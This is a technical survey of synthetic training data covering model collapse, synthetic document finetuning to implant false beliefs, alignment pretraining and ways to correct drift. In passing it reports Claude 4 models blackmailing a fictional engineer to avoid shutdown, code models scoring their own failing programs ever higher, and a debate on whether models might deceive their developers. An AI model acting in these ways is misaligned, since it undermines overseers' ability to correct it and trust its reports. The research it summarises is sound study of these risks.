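Regression has one correct set of coefficients, so "closer to the truth" has an exact meaning. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a language may have no single true model. A grader's knowledge also varies by subject, so repeated training could improve documents about, say, the Gallipoli landings while making those about the Delphi method worse, and an average score could hide this. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that another linear-regression result on collapse may not hold for modern generative models.

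For text, the theory supports the narrower claim that more rounds of the same filtering will not remove an error that a fixed verifier consistently favors. This claim depends little on the regression model, since it also follows from the arithmetic of accepted proportions above. The theory can't predict how large the final error would be in a language model, or how many rounds it would take to reach it.

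The regression model also can't lose variety, because the student adds the same amount of noise in every round. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop that can lose variety. In each round, people choose one of *K* outputs, usually one with a high reward *r*, and the next model trains on their choices. As *K* grows, the effect of each round approaches that of a stage of RL with a KL penalty at *β* = 1 and the previous model as the reference. Ten rounds would therefore raise the probability of text C, which contains the invented fact in the earlier three-text example, from 10% to over 99.9%.

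Repeating the cycle eventually leaves only the outputs with the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost nothing but aeroplanes. Rewarding images that the classifier could confidently place in any class also made the proportions of the ten classes increasingly unequal, although the reward did not specify a preferred class. A rubric that rewards clarity could similarly reduce the share of text about subjects that are hard to explain clearly.

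Keeping all the earlier data doesn't necessarily prevent this loss. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse a verifier that keeps the outputs closest to a fixed target. They prove that the average converges to the target and the variance falls to zero even when the original real data and every later round stay in the training set. The real data becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. A hospital that judged synthetic patient records against its own few patients could lose rare conditions in this way.

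### Recent tests on language models

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten rounds with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each about fifty times the size of SmolLM2-135M. They compared using no filter, keeping a random 70% of passages, and keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether it could be summarised faithfully.

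They tracked how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Only the quality filter sustained it; discarding text at random did not. This is evidence that a model can usefully verify text over several rounds, though the measure covers the structure of the language, not the truth of its claims.

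Tests on programming were less encouraging. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models on programs the models had written, using 5,000 per round. Most experiments used SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and the rest used three other model families. Every run ended with a lower score than it started with, whether the programs were unfiltered, filtered by fixed checks such as whether they compiled, or filtered by the model's own scores.

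The fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. Self-review could look strong early on but then stopped working. In the clearest case, the model gave its programs higher and higher scores while fewer of them were correct. Song and colleagues prove that a filter has no effect once it is equally likely to accept everything the generator writes. In the numerical example, this would mean that the verifier's belief moves with the student instead of staying at 1.2, so there is no distance left to remove.

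The results are better when a fixed verifier checks what the developer wants. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model writes programs and a formal checker tests whether they meet their specifications. Spreading the same total number of generated questions over more rounds gave better results. This fits the theory's case of an unbiased verifier, at least where the specification captures what the program should do.

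### Fixed and updated reference models

Yi and colleagues don't include a reference model, but adding one to the noise-free example is easy. Suppose each new estimate is 80% the result of the verifier's pull and 20% the reference's estimate, as might happen if a fifth of the training data came from the reference. The reference can be fixed, as a copy of the student from before the first round, or updated each round, as a copy of the student from the previous round.

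| Starting estimate | End point with no reference | End point with a fixed reference | End point with an updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.20 |

With an updated reference, the student still approaches the verifier's belief, but each round removes 24% of the distance instead of 30%. With a fixed reference, the student ends up between its starting estimate and the verifier's belief. This protects the student that started at 1.1, which was already more accurate than the verifier, but it leaves the student that started at 2.0 with almost three times the error it would otherwise have had.

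Ferbach and colleagues prove a related limit for whole distributions. If people choose between two outputs, and two thirds of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference, the model's KL divergence from that reference never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), regardless of the number of rounds. This limit does not hold if the reference is updated.

To keep text from deteriorating over repeated rounds, a fixed reference has to keep contributing to the training data or the objective. Starting every round from the same base model isn't enough. Guo and colleagues did so throughout their experiment, and the unfiltered text still deteriorated because each round's training data came from the previous round's model.

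That reference can also be real data. In the Ferbach experiment with CIFAR-10, mixing in real images kept the ten classes roughly equal while the average reward still rose. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against deliberate corruption of the selection. In the numerical example, if real data with the true value of 1.0 made up the fixed 20%, every student would end at about 1.11, leaving just over half of the verifier's error.

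## Can models tell synthetic documents from real ones, and does it matter?

Repeated filtering moves a student towards whatever its verifier marks as correct, even when that is wrong. Some developers cause this kind of shift on purpose. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they train a model on thousands of generated documents that all take a claim for granted, until it acts as if the claim were true. Safety researchers use SDF to create situations they can't stage, such as a model acting as if nobody is testing it. AI companies use similar documents to shape a model's character.

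Current models can often recognize synthetic documents when asked. In tests so far, this has made little difference to what the models learn from the documents. Researchers disagree about whether that will still hold for more capable models.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a particular claim is true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. For instance, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether a year would still be the same length.

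A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, thinks of ideas for each type, and writes the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas, and generated one to ten documents from each. Slocum and colleagues also had a model criticise and revise every document. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

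A grader in this process checks whether a document fits the described world, so it would reject an accurate recipe that gives 350°F.

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of a document mattered by having Claude revise poor documents, with a different aim each time. The originals contradicted the description, supported the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the description, or having them support the claim more directly, strengthened the model's belief in the claim substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

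With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using a larger number of distinct prompts to write them hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions. But it made the model much better at applying the claim in indirect ones, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget from how hot its ovens run.

### Which beliefs held up

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to nonsense. They compared SDF with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the parameters that store a particular fact. Parameter editing did poorly throughout. A prompted model used the claim in coding tasks and estimates about as readily as an SDF model, but often abandoned it when challenged.

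Models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) usually kept the implanted belief after being told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also usually kept it through four turns of debate with another model, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference up to about 1,200 tokens, the most that Slocum and colleagues tested, and models changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

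Training on the most absurd claims did not change models' answers consistently across tasks. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A model's answers might not reveal how it represents a claim internally, so Slocum and colleagues also used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes on true and false implanted claims to look for a single direction in the activations that separated the false claims from the true ones, even on subjects left out of the training.

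| Kind of claim | Example | Survived challenge | Strict probe separated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually | No |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
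| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Yes |

A model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can separate, because the probe may be picking up traces of how the documents were written. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe responded partly to how "normal" a statement seemed, and their documents did use words of surprise far more often than web text does. A grader reading single documents would probably miss this pattern.

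Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) used a newer tool that translates a model's activations into words. Before SDF, when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model worked with a false statement from its prompt, the tool produced words such as "false" and "wrong". After SDF on a claim, it rarely produced them for that claim but still did for other false statements. This supports the view that SDF changes more than the model's answers.

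Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single false claim also made models worse at telling whether things like Hogwarts or an invented river were real or fictional. The damage was much smaller in a model trained on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each document preceded by a prompt stating its fact. These prompts may have let the model tie each claim to its context instead of changing its general picture of the world.

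Sutradhar and Roger then used RL with no KL penalty to reward this model for acting on the stated fact without mentioning the prompt. Its belief scores rose, but they warn that it may simply have learned not to mention the prompt.

### Keeping an implanted fact in its place

A model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had won unanimous approval in the United States. In one of their examples, the model mentions Relyvrio to a user who asked about careers in healthcare policy.

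They reduced this in two ways. First, they put the same tag at the start of every synthetic document and excluded it from the training loss, so the model learned what follows the tag without learning to write it. The model could then associate the subject with the tag instead of with text in general. Second, they mixed in an equal amount of web text. Together, these changes removed many of the stray mentions while leaving the beliefs almost as strong. They also nearly stopped models from naming the implanted fact when asked what they had recently been trained on.

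A KL penalty helped too, though less than the tag. In a test on a small Qwen model, Slocum and colleagues applied the penalty only to the web text. This left the model free to change its predictions about the implanted claim but not about everything else. The penalty had a clear effect only at very large weights, between 100 and 1,000.

Apollo Research had the opposite problem. Its models could recall an implanted fact when asked directly but ignored it in the tasks Apollo wanted to study. Apollo therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text as well, so that the fact would influence the model more widely. Putting the test prompts at the start of the training documents worked even better for some models, but made others produce web-page text instead of assistant responses, and Apollo largely stopped doing it.

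After training, gpt-oss-120b also trailed off into gibberish in 2% to 10% of its answers, and some trained models scored lower on tests of instruction following and general knowledge. Apollo suspected that the gibberish came from training a chat model on text without chat formatting, so it may have little to do with the missing tag. Such damage matters less to a research team that only needs a model for one experiment than to a company that plans to release one.

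### Documents about how AI systems behave

The same method can change what a model predicts an AI will do. Web text contains many stories about AIs that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them may behave that way when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI.

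Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one safe action and one harmful but tempting action. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and similar sources, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the safe action and about as many in which it chose the harmful one. The remaining scenarios came from textbooks and had no documents written for them. In total, there were nearly 15 million documents, containing about 11 billion tokens. The documents with safe choices made up about 1% of one model's training data, and those with harmful choices made up about 1% of another's.

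| Training data | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. They lowered scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

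A reader in the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect arose because the documents closely resembled the test questions. The textbook results are good evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because no documents were written for those scenarios. But both sets of questions use the same two-choice format, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave over a long task.

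Surprisingly, after the later training, the model trained on the bad examples made harmful choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to suppress, in which case a model doesn't simply copy the AIs described in its training data.

Later studies found the benefits less dependable. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises a follow-up from OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which found that the effects tended to fade when models were trained to reason and that behaviour did not clearly improve in more realistic tests.

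Baines and colleagues invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, and trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter the AI should follow. They then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter called for. When the charter later called for a different crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model trained on the altered set still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before.

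A consistent set of documents can therefore give a model lasting knowledge of a rule without determining whether the model follows it. The documents seem to matter most when later examples don't show whether to follow it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical finetuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents each was trained on first.

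### How Anthropic wrote and checked its documents

Anthropic used this method on its Claude models after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its models should think and behave.

Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, then splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast that is sceptical about AI progress. It drafts documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites every draft with the constitution in its prompt. A grader then scores the documents for consistency with the constitution, and the developers keep only those that score well. Some documents are meant to be neutral or critical, so that the collection doesn't read like publicity.

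The instructions limit factual errors by requiring writers to avoid dates, links, named experts and detailed claims about the outside world, and the reviewer to be especially critical of any that remain. This is sensible, since a grader that can check claims only against the constitution could easily miss a false one about history. But it also makes the collection less like the web, where articles usually have dates and authors, and so perhaps easier to recognise as synthetic.

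With a large set of these documents and stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The rate kept falling as the collection grew to about 350 million tokens. The improvement also lasted through RL on tasks designed to make the model harmless. This doesn't contradict Baines and colleagues' findings, because Anthropic's later training reinforced the documents, while theirs included examples that went against them.

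Kutasov and colleagues also found documents better than chats for teaching the model what the constitution says. The advantage of documents is less clear for shaping behaviour. Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas worked as well on tests of harmful behaviour as training on 85 million tokens of chats that closely resembled the tests. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also reports that finetuning Gemini 3 Flash on chats instilled the traits robustly.

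Anthropic's tests on the advice chats also support the finding that consistency matters more than realism. Skipping the step that rewrote users' messages, partly to make them sound more like real people, raised the rate of harmful behaviour from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the step that rewrote Claude's answers to fit the constitution better raised it to 19%.

### Do models notice, and does it change what they learn?

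Slocum and colleagues showed the original Llama model 40 of the training documents for each claim and asked how synthetic they looked. For most claims, it rated them highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. Training on the same documents still changed the model's beliefs.

After training, the model rated documents about its implanted claim as more realistic than before, and for some of the more plausible claims it rated them as more realistic than actual web text. A developer who asks a student to identify synthetic text should therefore do so before training the student on it. Revising the documents removed obvious placeholders but didn't reliably hide their origin. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised versions as more synthetic than the drafts.

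Since models could recognise the documents, Slocum and colleagues tried making the signs much stronger:

| Change | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|
| Attribute claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none | No clear difference |
| Begin each document with a warning that it is synthetic and false | Weaker only for absurd claims |
| Add a list of the false statements to the warning | Weaker only for absurd claims |
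| First train the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF | No clear difference |
| Train on chats with an instruction to pretend the claim is true | Belief did not form |

When asked, the model could conclude from the warnings that the documents were false, but next-token training apparently made little use of that ability. The instruction to pretend may have worked because the model learned the claim as part of a role, which it dropped when the instruction was gone. The instruction was fully effective only in chats. At the top of an ordinary document, it weakened the belief but did not always prevent it.

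These results also suggest that labelling flawed synthetic data does not make it safe. If a student model can learn a claim from a document marked as false, a general label such as "written by AI" is unlikely to stop it from learning a wrong date for the Gallipoli landings. The error has to be removed or corrected before training.

### Could the documents make a model distrust its developers?

The online post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* predicts that capable models will notice that many of the documents describing good AIs are fabrications, which nothing else in the training data refers to. Such a model might then identify with the familiar story of a child who is raised on a false picture of the world, discovers the truth and rebels against its parents. This could make the model more likely to deceive its developers, and the problem might not appear until models were capable enough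 to hide it. The author prefers openly stated principles, such as Claude's constitution, to invented evidence about the world.

One reply objected that there was no evidence for this, and that a model given a good character early on has less reason to resent its training than one whose developers change its character later. It also cited Slocum and colleagues' result that how reliable a source looks hardly affects learning. This weakens one step of the argument, which relied on earlier work suggesting that models learn less from documents that look unreliable. It doesn't settle the main question, because the experiments measured whether models believed a claim, not whether they trusted their developers.

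In another reply, a commenter argued that a model is unlikely to be reasoning during pretraining about why it is being shown a document. To resent the documents later, it would have to remember them in detail, and by then it would also have trained on synthetic text written for many other purposes, so it would have little reason to single these out. The author answered that these documents make claims about the world, whereas synthetic mathematics problems do not, and that a model might care about the difference. The distinction is fair, but it applies less to Anthropic's documents than to the false claims in SDF experiments. Anthropic's stories are openly fictional, and its instructions keep most claims about the outside world out of the other documents, although a generated podcast transcript about the constitution still records a conversation that never took place.

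The author also pointed out that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per claim, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion, and that larger models might come to represent synthetic documents differently from real ones. The strict probes could already detect such a difference for the less plausible claims. The existing experiments can't rule out the concern, but none of them shows a model becoming suspicious of its developers, and the author also describes the evidence as weak.

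Both sides liked the idea of telling models what the documents are for. The experiments with warnings suggest that this would weaken the training little, since a model can learn from a document openly marked as synthetic. The effect could depend on the wording, however. A model might still learn the intended behavior from a story with a note saying it was written to show how an AI should behave, but an instruction to pretend to be the AI in the story might teach the model only to play a part.

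## What can correct the drift that graders and KL penalties leave?

Labelling a document as synthetic doesn't stop a student model from learning its mistakes, so a developer has to find and correct them before training. When the generator, the grader and the reference model share a mistake, the developer has to correct it with an outside source: human-written text, retrieved documents, a program that computes the answer, or a person who checks it.

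### Real text in the mixture

The simplest source of outside information is organic text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing all earlier training data with the latest model's output each round and adding that output to everything collected so far. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories kept rising with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. When the synthetic replacement set was as large as the accumulated one, error still rose, but more slowly.

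In linear regression, if each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, the data from round *i* is 1/*i* of the whole, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the final error is at most about 1.64 times that of the first round.

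Accumulation preserves the starting data, whether or not that data is real. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. Accumulation also doesn't preserve everything. In a test on photographs of faces, the image generator still produced the main kinds of variation but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

Theorists disagree about how much real data a developer needs. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for a simplified model that some damage generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in *Position* that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to avoid collapse but isn't necessary, because error stays bounded when synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it, even as the real share falls towards zero. Both can be right, since a bounded error can still be larger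 than the error from training on real data alone. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that developers need more human data than earlier work implied.

Recent experiments put numbers on the benefit. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, fine-tuned OPT-125m for ten rounds on a mixture of Wikipedia text and the previous model's output, starting each round from the original pretrained model. Perplexity on human text began at 47:

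| Fresh human text in each round | Final perplexity | Rare words still in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026), a 125-million-parameter model remained stable for 50 rounds when 10% of each round's text was real. The paper also proves that if data accumulate and real data make up a share *α* of what each round adds, the distance from the true distribution after *t* rounds shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−*α*), provided the model could learn that fast from real data alone. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds at *α* = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many at *α* = 0.1. The proof does not directly cover the next-token objective of language models, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how slow the correction might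 be.

The best mixture for training a student is a separate question. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, counted the compute used to generate rewrites as part of the training budget. They estimated from small runs that the best share of rewrites rises from under 10% at their smallest budget to 32% at 10²² operations. They then trained 22-billion-parameter models with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites, and the 32% model predicted varied real text best.

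For mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text reached 100%, probably because the rewriting model had trained on specialised collections that the web corpus lacked, so its rewrites also added outside information. When Roberts and colleagues limited the organic text to 5 billion tokens, the best share for a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 13% to 71% as the training budget grew.

Other experiments give different figures. Kang and colleagues found that good mixtures converged on about 30% rephrased text. With textbook-style data, a one-third share eventually beat web text alone, but a two-thirds share did worse. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports best shares of about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for one twice that size. The best ratio depends on the type of synthetic text, the budget and the task, so a developer can't safely copy one from another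 project. The ratios in these studies also rest on prediction error and benchmark scores, neither of which would reveal many wrong dates.

Real text mainly corrects lost variety and distorted proportions, but it can't correct mistakes that it also contains. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data have a fixed bias, repeated training converges to that bias.

Real text can also go out of date. Le invented 2,000 people, gave each a home city, and had some of them move between rounds. With 30% fresh text per round and a 40% chance of moving, the model named a former city for 8% of people. The share rose to 21% when each round continued from the previous model's parameters instead of the original ones. It was at most 3% for a model trained only on fresh text.

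Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to reduce the amount of model-written text in their organic data. The rule is sensible for measuring the effect of rewrites, but anyone who uses it to collect human-written text will get nothing on later events.

### Retrieved documents

Adding real text to the mixture doesn't remove false sentences from the synthetic text. To find them, a developer can retrieve documents on the same subject and compare them with the generator's output.

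Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built this comparison into RL. For each prompt, they searched the web in advance and saved up to ten pages. During training, a program picked the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked whether the answer contradicted them. The reward was 0 if it found any contradiction and 1 otherwise. A KL penalty helped preserve the starting model's correct answers.

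An all-or-nothing reward cut the share of false claims in an 8-billion-parameter model's long answers by 39.3%. On short questions, where the model could say it didn't know, the rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. A reward based on the percentage of correct claims reduced errors less and lowered the model's score on a chat benchmark by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward.

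This check would catch "the 1930s" if a retrieved page gave the 1950s. But it rejects only claims that a passage contradicts, so an invented quotation from a minor official could easily pass. Chen and colleagues also discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three pages. This was reasonable for training, but it removed the obscure subjects that a generator is most likely to invent things about.

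Copying text from real documents leaves a generator less room for error. In *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026), the generator turns web pages into questions and answers, and at least 80% of each answer has to come directly from the page. To save computation, the generator marks only the first and last words of a passage, and a program pastes in everything between them. A date inside a copied passage can't change, but it can still be wrong on the page, and an accurate passage may not answer the question.

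Documents can also improve a loop in which a model trains on questions it generates. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As the Reasoner, it tries to answer the question eight times without seeing the document. The Reasoner earns a reward for each answer that matches the Challenger's. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the attempts match, so the questions get harder as the Reasoner improves.

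With 20,000 documents, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics and reasoning tests from 35.8% to 44.9%. R-Zero, a similar method without documents, reached 39.5%. In a direct test of the documents' contribution, the model scored 43.9% when trained with them and 40.7% when trained without them. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier results in which the accuracy of R-Zero's own answer labels fell from 79% to 63% after a few rounds.

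SPICE checks that a question has the right format, but nothing independent checks that the Challenger has read the document correctly. The reward gives some protection, because if the Challenger's answer is wrong and the Reasoner keeps giving the right one, none of the Reasoner's attempts match and the Challenger gets almost no reward. But the same model plays both roles, so it may make the same mistake in each.

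All of these methods depend on good sources. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares a model's continuation of a web page with the original human one. The judge's instructions describe the original as accurate. Training with these judgements improved factuality by a relative 36.2%, so the assumption is often good enough. On the Gallipoli page, however, the instructions would push the judge toward accepting the inflated death toll and rejecting a more accurate one. Retrieving several sources would help if they were independent, but many web pages repeat one another's mistakes.

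A small set of sources also limits what a student can learn. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic corpus made from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some other documents. Its developers wrote a fifth of the questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a student trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. Their models did well for the amount of training they received, but lagged on tests of broad web knowledge.

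### Running code and checking proofs

A program can supply an answer that none of the models could have produced. For the arithmetic exercises in *It's All Training*, the developers took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers at random and recalculated each solution in code, so the generator's arithmetic errors couldn't affect the answers.

Programming exercises can work the same way. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks and tries to solve them, and Python checks the results by running the code. When Liu and colleagues ran this method on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average score rose from 35.8% to 40.7%. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 89.3% on school mathematics, but only from 51.6% to 52.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

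Running code tests it only on the inputs someone tries. A formal proof can cover every possible input, as in the earlier experiment where a checker compared programs with their specifications. But the specification has to include every requirement that matters. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a proof checker will correctly accept a program that always returns an empty list. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

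Even a complete specification may not describe the world accurately. In the telephone-lease problem, a program can check the arithmetic, but the rule that the business should spread the cost evenly comes from accounting practice. A program given the wrong rule would confirm the wrong expense just as reliably. A program also can't calculate a fact such as when the Delphi method began.

Execution and proof are therefore best at correcting wrong calculations, broken code and invalid deductions. A developer can use them on parts of an ordinary document, for example to check that a table adds up, but the numbers still need a source.

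### People and later events

An expert can check both whether a text meets its specification and whether the specification is right, but reviewers often check something narrower. For *SynClaimEval* (2025), a project on verifying claims in long documents, three annotators compared the labels of synthetic claims with the source text. They agreed with 97.2% to 99.2% of the labels, depending on the type of claim. This is good evidence that the labels matched the sources, but it doesn't show that the sources were true.

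The reviewer also has to know the subject. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) points out that legal claims often contain unstated assumptions and depend on the jurisdiction, which makes false ones hard to detect. For example, a sentence might cite a real ruling for a deadline that applies only in another state. A general reader who looked up the ruling would find the deadline there and accept the sentence.

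No team can read millions of documents, but a random sample can put a limit on the error rate. Suppose experts check 300 documents drawn at random from the final corpus and find no errors. If a share *p* of the corpus is faulty, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^300.

If a fraction *p* of documents contain errors, the probability that experts find none in a sample of 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.01. At 95% confidence, the error rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 100,000 faulty documents in a corpus of ten million. In general, finding no errors in *n* documents gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 documents and finding no errors. If the experts had found three errors in the 300, the upper limit would be about 2.6%.

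This calculation assumes that the experts notice every error. If they notice only 80%, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.2%. A small sample is also likely to miss rare patterns. If one document in a thousand contains the same invented quotation, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it.

The overall limit may also leave problems in one subject unnoticed. If 1% of the corpus is about military history, a sample of 300 will contain about three documents on it. A developer worried about that subject should draw a separate sample from it. If each document takes an hour to check, each further sample of 300 will take another 300 hours.

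Developers can use later events to check claims that they couldn't check against any document at the time. For example, they can compare a synthetic harvest forecast with the actual harvest. They can also use real text written later to find out what a student model has lost. Le collected 20,700 abstracts of language-processing papers written after OPT-125m's pretraining and trained the model on them for ten rounds, with 30% real text in each.

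Le then tested how well the model predicted unseen abstracts from the same period, compared with a model trained only on real ones. In the late rounds, the additional error was 0.48 nats per rare word and 0.21 per frequent word. When each round continued from the previous model's parameters, the figure for rare words was 0.83 and still rising. This kind of test is slow, and it provides little information about old facts that nobody writes about any more.

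The supply of new human knowledge may depend on AI. In Le's theoretical model, people can find a fact themselves at a cost *c*, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer, or ask a language model at almost no cost. More people ask as long as the language model's accuracy is above 1 − *c*, and their writing, including any mistakes they copied, goes into the next training set. Accuracy then settles at 1 − *c*, or 70% if *c* is 0.3. If people can check each answer at a cost of 0.05 and research the fact themselves when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le did not test this with real users, but it is a good reason to make sources easy to check.

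### Measuring drift with independent checks

A developer also needs to measure whatever drift remains, using checks that weren't used in training. The developer can set aside organic documents before generation begins. After each round, the developer runs the checks on a sample of perhaps 1,000 synthetic documents and on organic documents about the same subjects. Comparing two organic samples shows roughly how much difference to expect by chance.

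| Check | What to measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | Split each document into separate claims, and have a grader not used in training compare them with retrieved sources | Errors in the sources, unstated assumptions and facts left out |
| Topic coverage | Sort both collections into several hundred narrow subjects and compare the shares | False claims within a subject |
| Repeated phrases | Count names, opening sentences and short word sequences across the whole corpus | The same argument or story in different words |
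| Perplexity spread | Score both collections with one fixed base model, and compare the tails as well as the averages | Fluent errors, which may have ordinary perplexity |
| Student performance | Train small students on each mixture, and test them on real text published later | Rare errors, and facts that the test text doesn't mention |

Of these checks, only the one for whether claims are supported tests directly for false statements, so it deserves the most human attention. If a faithfulness judge supplied the reward, as in SynPro, the developer should use a different judge for this check and have people review some of its verdicts.

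The other checks can disagree. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) reports that perplexity on real text kept falling as researchers added synthetic data, while most question-answering scores peaked and then declined. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary web text had the widest vocabulary of their training sets and the lowest KL divergence to the test sets, yet did not produce the best student models. Measuring closeness to real text is therefore useful for detecting drift but is a poor way to choose training data.

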